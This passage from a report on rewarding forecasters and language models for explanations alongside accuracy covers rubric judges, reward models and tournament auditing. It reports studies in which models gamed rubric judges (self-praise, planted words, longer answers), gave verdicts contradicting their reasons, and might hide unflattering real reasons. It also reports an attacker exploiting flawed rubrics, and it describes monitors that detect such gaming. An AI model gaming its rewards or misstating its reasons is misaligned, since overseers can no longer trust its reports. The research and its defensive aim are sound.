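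In the two versions with only the rubric reward, the model had no notebook, so the judge scored the whole record at once instead of segment by segment. The PPO version did worse than the untrained model on Polymarket questions, and the share of its forecasts on the right side of 50% fell from 70% to 65%. The GRPO version improved and did almost as well as the GRPO version with segments. Both versions also skipped the fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of segments. The large difference between PPO and GRPO suggests that the training method, or chance in a single run, mattered about as much as the reward.

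Training also made the reasoning longer. It averaged 32,700 tokens per question after fine-tuning, 38,000 after PPO and 41,200 after GRPO, even though the judge was told not to reward length. Some of the extra reasoning may be useful, since the models also updated their notebooks more often. Longer reasoning may also give the judge more to award points for.

Copying the market may explain part of the gain in accuracy. The rubric gives credit for basing a probability on a market price. In one published example, the model finds a high price on Polymarket, cites it and raises its forecast to 94%. Citing the price is good disclosure, but copying it adds nothing for a buyer who can look it up.

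Chai and colleagues also prove that scoring segments can give a less noisy signal than waiting for outcomes, without changing what the model learns on average. The proof assumes that a segment's score equals how much the segment changes the expected final reward. Their rubric doesn't meet this assumption, because a careful search that finds nothing new can still score well. They didn't train the same model on accuracy for comparison, so we don't know whether training on the rubric improves forecasting more than training on the Brier score does.

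The notebook may improve faithfulness more than the rubric does. Because the software deletes the search results, earlier research can affect the final forecast only through the notebook. But the model can still use information from its original training, or weigh the notebook entries differently than its explanation indicates.

### Reasons multiplied by correctness

In their experiments on reward models, Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding both the verdict and the reasons. Their training data came from HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which experts wrote down why they preferred one answer. A language model split each expert's comments into separate points. During training, another model matched these points one-to-one with the reward model's reasons, so a single vague reason couldn't match several human ones.

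The score for reasons is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the list. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. Matches make up all of the list through the first reason and two-thirds of it through the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. Adding more guesses at the end of the list does not lower the score. The final reward is this score if the verdict is right and zero if it is wrong.

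The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3 on two tests of whether a reward model picks the better answer.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion parameters, reasons × verdict | **86.7%** | **79.1%** |
| 30 billion parameters, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30 billion parameters, reasons × verdict | **87.1%** | **82.0%** |

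One-sided praise almost disappeared. Agreement with human reasons was 25% before training. It fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward but rose to 37% with the new reward. On creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons, it rose only from 24% to 25%. Much of what the model learned was therefore specific to the first group of experts or their subjects. A language model trained on the new reward model's verdicts scored 69% on a test of creative writing, compared with 62% for one trained on verdicts from the verdict-only version.

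When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. This suggests that a model can give the same reasons as humans without basing its verdict on them. It can learn which reasons people tend to list, just as Ruth can look up the budget record after copying her forecast. Rewarding the product discourages wrong verdicts but doesn't check whether a right verdict came from the reasons given before it.

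There is some indirect evidence that the reasons influenced the verdicts. The model writes its reasons before its verdict, and rewarding better reasons led to better verdicts. A counterfactual test, like the one in Counterfactual Simulation Training, would give more direct evidence.

Matching human reasons also makes more sense for these models than for forecasters. The correct verdict for these models is by definition the one people preferred, so people's reasons are a natural standard, although people misreport their reasons too. A forecast has to match events, and the most valuable part of its explanation may be an unusual argument that the experts missed. Multiplying the reason score by a Brier score would also bring back the distortions described earlier, which come from multiplying scores together.

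### Gaming the rubric

A model trained on a rubric learns whatever raises the judge's score, including ways to exploit the judge's quirks. Developers usually can't tell real improvement from exploited quirks because they have no independent measure of quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding known quirks to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an ordinary rubric judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a specific format. Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of quality.

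This happened in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after ordinary rubric training, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On a test of following instructions, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3, and 23.7.

The model started gaming some features much sooner than others. Early in training, the favored words and blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the model started gaming them after 68 to 116 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to start gaming it. If this pattern holds for forecasting, a model would most quickly learn to fake features that do accompany good explanations, such as citing past cases. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence for that.

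Gaming started earlier when bonuses were larger, but once it started, it spread at about the same speed at every bonus size. A small explanation weight may therefore delay gaming without preventing it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for gaming in training logs by comparing early answers with later ones, without access to the planted bonus. The best version found the start of gaming in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read each step by itself, missed it in three of the six. The researchers tested only detection and left fixes to future work.

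Sometimes the rubric itself is at fault, especially when a language model wrote it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that demand a firm conclusion the evidence can't support. One task requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the supplied evidence includes no trials of prevention. A model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials had shown an effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence didn't allow an estimate scored 36.

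Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. An attacking model then read each rubric and tried to score at least as well as the honest answer while making unsupported claims. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it succeeded on 36% to 98%. The study didn't train any models, so these rates show what a capable attacker can do after reading the rubric. A model in training might find fewer of the faults or take longer to find them.

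The rates also depend on the checker used to identify unsupported claims. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 attacks and their scores, and changed only the model used as the checker. The success rate was 33% with one model, 67% with another and 76% with a third.

### The judge and the remedies

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical questions and rubrics, separately with each of five judges. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore added about as much to the score as training with the worst judge did.

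Training with some judges led to very long answers. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, 97% of the answers from the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training. The trained model scored 0.208 on that sample, lower than the untrained model's 0.266, perhaps partly because the limit cut off its answers. With another judge, GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty shortened the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

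Using several judges helps only if the organizer combines them carefully. Liu and colleagues tried combining judges in pairs. When the two judges disagreed strongly about an answer, one method replaced the answer's reward with the group's average, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. Another method gave more weight to the more confident judge. For example, if one judge is certain of a 4 out of 5 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, the second judge gets half as much weight as the first, and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of the 3.5 that equal weights would give.

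| Judges during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Two judges, plain average | 0.307 |
| Two judges, plain average, strong disagreements neutralized | 0.347 |
| Two judges, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Two judges, weighted by confidence, strong disagreements neutralized | **0.364** |

The plain averages used a different pair of judges from the weighted averages. GPT-4o-mini, which graded the HealthBench answers, was also one of the two judges in the weighted averages, so the model may have learned what that judge favors as well as how to give better medical answers. On a science exam with an answer key, the best two-judge method scored 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge. Neutralizing disagreements could also be a drawback in forecasting, where two judges may disagree about an explanation because its argument is new.

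DeepForecaster's gate, which scores fabrication −1, is a sensible precaution. Nobody has measured its effect on fabrication or accuracy, because Chai and colleagues didn't train a version without it. The closest measurement comes from the reward models, where contradictions appeared when reasons alone earned the reward and stopped when reasons were rewarded only if the verdict was right.

Better rubrics can make the attacker much less successful. When Qin and colleagues used rubrics written from a checked list of the claims that the evidence allowed, the attacker failed on all 45 hard tasks. But someone has to prepare and check that list for every task. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence takes less work. It lowered the attacker's success rate from 36% to 22% for one rubric writer, from 42% to 36% for another and from 67% to 49% for a third. Only the last drop was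 clearly larger than chance would explain, and it no longer was after correcting for the three comparisons.

Replacing the rubric with a new one mostly changes which tasks are vulnerable. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks. On 27 tasks, the attacker succeeded against some versions and failed against others, but its average success rate was still 63%. Frequent replacement might stop a model in training from relying on a loophole in one rubric. It would help less with a fault that most versions share, such as giving full marks for a definite number when the evidence doesn't support one. The study didn't test whether new rubrics reduce gaming during training.

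## Setting up and auditing a joint reward

An organizer can't undo some mistakes in a joint reward. A reader can't forget a number, and a judge can't forget how the vote went. This makes the order of the steps important:

1. Decide what the explanation is for.
2. Record the forecast and the explanation before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Hide the number from the people who read the explanation.
4. Have an outcome-blind judge rate the explanation.
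5. Set the explanation weight.
6. Draw the cases for counterfactual tests.
7. Pay.
8. Compare the measures over time.

### Purpose and records

An explanation can give a buyer sound background, improve a reader's forecast or reveal the forecaster's real reasons, and each purpose needs its own measure. Someone briefing a minister needs sound background, which a fact-checker can assess. Someone combining five analysts' forecasts needs to know their real reasons, because all five may have relied on the same betting site, which should not be counted five times. Choosing the purpose first keeps the organizer from paying for polished writing just because it is easy to rate. An organizer who wants two of these things must pay for two kinds of measurement. A buyer who wants only an accurate number should set λ to zero.

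Software should store each forecast and explanation with a timestamp and block later edits, so that forecasters can't rewrite their reasons after events undermine them. They can still update, but each update becomes a new entry. The first entry is usually the most informative. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed only first explanations, partly because later ones in the tournament were more procedural and often just cited the passage of time.

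Forecasters should also file before they read each other's explanations, so that Ruth can't borrow her reasons from the second analyst. This makes the first round less informed, but a second round can make up for it. In the Delphi method, which Srinivasan and colleagues describe, organizers alternate between collecting opinions with justifications and sharing the justifications with the group. For a language model, the record should include the model's version, its instructions and every page it read, because a counterfactual test requires running the same forecast again.

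### Explanation before or after the forecast

For people, the evidence favors asking for the number before the explanation. Explaining first shifted people's judgments in the jam study and in the experiments Koehler reviewed. Koriat's volunteers explained answers they had already chosen, which didn't hurt their judgments, and writing an opposing reason even helped. None of these experiments had people forecast real events in both orders, so the evidence is indirect.

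A cautious organizer can ask for a probability, then an explanation that includes the best reason against it, then a final probability. The accuracy payment should be the average of the two Brier scores, because a forecaster paid only for the final probability could enter anything for the first. The organizer can then compare the two to see how far writing the explanation moved her, without waiting for the outcome. This takes a little more of her time, and she may still defend her first probability out of pride, or skew it from the start to fit a story she already has in mind.

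*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* points out that a language model's explanation can have caused its answer only if the explanation was written first, but one written afterwards may still accurately describe what caused the answer. A buyer who wants the real reasons needs an accurate description, so either order could work in principle.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of explaining before and after answering. Eight models answered questions about a picture and about a copy with one object removed. The researchers measured how far the removal shifted each model's answer probabilities and whether its explanations mentioned the object. On one set of questions, the average correlation between these two measures was .30 when models explained after answering and .20 when they explained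 first. On the other set, it was .26 and .13. The correlation was higher for every model on both sets when the explanation came after the answer, and most of the difference remained among questions on which both orders gave the same answer.

Even .30 is a weak correlation, and questions about pictures are very different from forecasts. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Mayne and colleagues, who randomized the order, drew the same conclusions from models' reasoning traces as from explanations written for users.

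Explaining first has another drawback for forecasting. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* found that models tended to be more confident in their answers after writing an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that coupling answers and explanations can make them more consistent, but a model can do this by changing its forecast to fit the explanation.

A reasonable compromise is to have the model reason in an unrated scratchpad, give its forecast, and then write an explanation for the reader. Developers can apply the accuracy reward to the scratchpad and forecast, and the rating only to the explanation. A high rating then no longer directly reinforces a forecast that was distorted to suit the explanation, although some influence may remain because the same network writes everything. However, the reward does not tie the explanation to the scratchpad, so this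 design depends heavily on counterfactual tests.

### Readers and judges

Hiding Ruth's forecast keeps readers from copying it and judges from rewarding confidence. Whoever removes it from her explanation should leave in any odds or polls she cites, since these are evidence. But judges then can't check whether the explanation supports the forecast. The organizer can partly make up for this by asking readers for their own probability. If their estimates settle around 55% and Ruth forecast 97%, the organizer can ask her about the difference without making her pay depend on agreement.

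Judges should rate explanations before the event, so that the outcome can't influence their ratings. This means rating every explanation promptly, which a language model can do cheaply. Karvetski and colleagues estimate a cost of about 1.8 cents per explanation with Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than the one they used. For old questions, leaving the outcome out of the prompt isn't enough to prevent hindsight if the model's training data may contain it.

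The organizer should also keep the judge's prompt fixed. When Karvetski and colleagues varied the prompt while still scoring all sixty patterns together, between 5% and 18% of GPT-4o's scores changed. A new prompt halfway through a season could therefore look like a change in the forecasters. If the organizer has to switch, the judge should rate the same batch of explanations with both prompts. A second judge, whose ratings never affect pay, adds to the cost but gives the organizer ratings to compare with those that do.

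### Setting the weight

The right weight λ on the explanation rating depends on how much the rating rises as the forecast moves, which a pilot can measure. Several writers each write the best explanation they can for forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on the same questions, and the judge rates them all without seeing the numbers. The slope of the ratings against the forecast is k. Under the Brier score, the reported forecast is expected to shift by λk/2 from what the writer believes, so an organizer who will tolerate a shift of b should keep λ below 2b/k.

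For a tolerance of two percentage points, a slope of 0.4 allows a λ of 0.1, but the slope of 1.5 in Ruth's budget example allows only 0.027. At that weight, the best possible explanation earns less than 0.03 Brier points more than the worst, which may be too little to make anyone write carefully. In that case, the organizer can pay a flat fee for every explanation that meets a modest standard. The pilot takes up writers' time, and the organizer has to repeat it as forecasters learn what the judge scores highly.

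### Cases for counterfactual tests

The organizer should list possible changes to the evidence in advance and draw from the list at random after the forecaster has filed, so that a model can't prepare for particular changes. The list should include changes to evidence that the explanation mentions, changes to evidence that it leaves out, and a placebo, such as an article reworded without changing its content. The placebo helps show how much editing alone affects the forecast. In the picture study, running pictures through the editing program without removing anything shifted one model's answer probabilities by 0.035 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.096 when the program removed an object.

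The test should measure how far the forecast moves, not whether it crosses 50%. A yes-or-no version of the picture test gave average scores between 0.90 and 0.95 for both orders, because an explanation could fail only if the model's top answer changed, which rarely happened.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs* proves that if a test only checks whether an explanation mentions influential evidence, the explanation can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input. An organizer should therefore report two rates: how often explanations mention evidence that affected the forecast, and how often they mention evidence that didn't. Combining the rates into one correlation can favor short explanations when few changes to the input affect the forecast. On one dataset in that study, only 1.4% of the changes altered a large model's answer.

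*Verbosity Tradeoffs* also warns that a model trained on faithfulness along with other measures could learn to explain itself faithfully except when human judges would disapprove of its real reasons. The cases should therefore include some where the real reason is likely to be unflattering, such as copying the odds, and the organizer should report those results separately.

A score well below 1 doesn't prove that explanations are invented, because randomness in a forecaster's answers limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues measured a gain of 36% for Qwen3-32B's explanations, but even a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 78%. Gains also vary by subject, from an average of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes, so the organizer should draw cases from every topic in the tournament.

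Testing every explanation would be impractical, but testing a small random sample can show whether a forecaster often invents them. If a forecaster invents one explanation in five and the test is reliable, checking ten will catch at least one invented explanation 89% of the time. With human forecasters, the organizer has to rely on advance commitments instead.

### Paying three forecasters

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and readers start at 50%. Forecaster A reports 60% and gives her real reasons. B also reports 60% but invents reasons that sound better. C raises her forecast to 80% because that makes the best story. Readers adopt the forecast they are given. Accuracy is 1 minus the expected Brier score, and reader improvement is the expected gain in log score.

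| Forecaster | Report | Rating | Accuracy | Accuracy + 0.3 × rating | Reader improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, real reasons | 60% | 0.5 | **0.76** | 0.91 | **0.020** |
| B, invented reasons | 60% | 0.7 | **0.76** | 0.97 | **0.020** |
| C, bent forecast | 80% | 0.9 | 0.72 | **0.99** | −0.085 |

Adding the rating to accuracy ranks the three in the opposite order from what the buyer wants. Lowering λ puts C behind B once λ is below 0.2 and behind A once it is below 0.1, but B beats A at any λ above zero. Rewarding reader improvement puts C last and leaves A and B tied, because their readers end up at the same number. Only a counterfactual test can separate A from B, by showing that B's forecast doesn't respond to the evidence she cites.

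That test could support a penalty only if the bonus for ratings is small. Suppose the organizer tests one explanation in ten, and the test fails 80% of invented explanations and 5% of honest ones. At λ = 0.3, B gains 0.06 by inventing reasons. To cancel this gain, the penalty for failing must be at least 0.06/(0.1 × 0.75) = 0.8, which is more than her expected accuracy score. Few organizers would impose that based on one noisy test. At λ = 0.03, a penalty of 0.08 is enough.

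Most of the money should therefore go to accuracy, paid in proportion to a proper score rather than as a prize for the top few. The organizer can pay a flat fee for acceptable explanations before the event, so that hindsight can't influence the payment, but this sometimes means paying for the explanation of a poor forecast. Paying for reader improvement makes sense where the organizer already has readers. As in Srinivasan and colleagues' mechanism, the organizer should refuse any forecast without an explanation, even though this will occasionally exclude a good forecast.

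### How slowly outcomes reveal bending

Suppose Ruth believes 60% on every question but reports 70%. When the event happens, the exaggeration improves her Brier score by 0.07, and when it doesn't, it worsens her score by 0.13. The average loss is 0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.098. For the average loss to be two standard errors above zero, the number of questions has to be

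(2 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 380.

Collecting 380 questions at one a week takes more than seven years. Even then, by chance, the measured loss will still be below two standard errors about half the time. The number of questions needed is 16q(1 − q)/b² for a belief q and a bend b, so halving the bend quadruples it. A bend of 20 points takes about 96 questions to detect, and a bend of 5 points about 1,500. The questions also have to be independent, unlike ten questions about the same coalition.

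This calculation assumes that the organizer knows Ruth's honest forecast. An organizer who doesn't know it can check whether events she rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. If only 60% of them happen, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 96 such questions. But honest overconfidence can produce the same gap.

Comparing forecasts with each other is much faster because it doesn't require outcomes. For each question, the organizer randomly assigns one forecaster to the joint reward and another to a reward for accuracy alone. If the difference between two such forecasts has a standard deviation of 20 points, an average shift of 10 points reaches two standard errors after 16 questions. However, this leaves half the forecasters with no reward for explaining well. The comparison also detects only shifts that tend in one direction, such as away from 50%, and can't distinguish deliberate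 misreporting from a belief that changed during writing.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | How to measure it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while accuracy stays flat | Track the average paid rating, the unpaid judge's rating and the Brier score relative to the crowd | Forecasters are explaining equally good forecasts better |
| Explanations lengthen | Track the median word count and the correlation between length and rating | The questions have become more complicated |
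| Forecasts drift toward the judge's view | Have the judge record a probability before reading, and compare forecasters on the joint reward with those paid only for accuracy | The judge's view is public, and forecasters on the joint reward happen to follow it more closely |
| Readers are persuaded but not improved | Track how far readers move and how much their log score improves | Too few questions have resolved |

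Wang and colleagues offer a more precise method for detecting the first sign. They planted known quirks in a rubric judge, then tracked the gap between the score used in training and a clean score without the planted bonus. They also tracked the share of top-scoring answers that showed the suspect feature. They dated the start of gaming to the first step where both measures passed a threshold. In one run, changing the threshold moved that date from step 301 to step 443, so an organizer should fix the thresholds beforehand. The judge whose score doesn't count toward the reward can stand in for the clean score, but it won't reveal any preference it shares with the judge whose score does.

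An organizer usually doesn't know which feature to look for. Wang and colleagues used a detection agent to guess what had changed between early and late answers, count how often it appeared and then narrow down when it began. The simpler monitors they tested did no better when they were also given the scores. In all but one of the runs with gaming, the planted feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of the start, so developers should compare checkpoints more often than every 100 steps.

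Length is the easiest sign to track, and it strongly swayed the tournament's raters. The median length is a better measure than the average, which a few very long explanations can pull up. An organizer can also add fifty words of filler to some explanations and see whether the judge's ratings rise.

Measuring drift toward the judge requires comparing two gaps on each question. The first is between a forecaster on the joint reward and one rewarded only for accuracy, and the second is between the judge and an accuracy-only forecaster. If the first gap is typically a fifth of the second, forecasters are moving about a fifth of the way toward the judge. The organizer should use different accuracy-only forecasters for the two gaps, since one person's error would otherwise appear in both and look like drift.

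An explanation can also change readers' forecasts more but improve them less. If an event has a 70% chance, an explanation that moves readers from 50% to 80% improves their expected log score by about a third less than one that moves them only to 70%.

When a warning sign appears, the organizer can stop paying for ratings on a random half of the questions and leave everything else unchanged. If explanations on those questions become shorter and forecasts less extreme, while readers improve just as much, then paying for ratings was encouraging longer explanations and more extreme forecasts without helping readers more.
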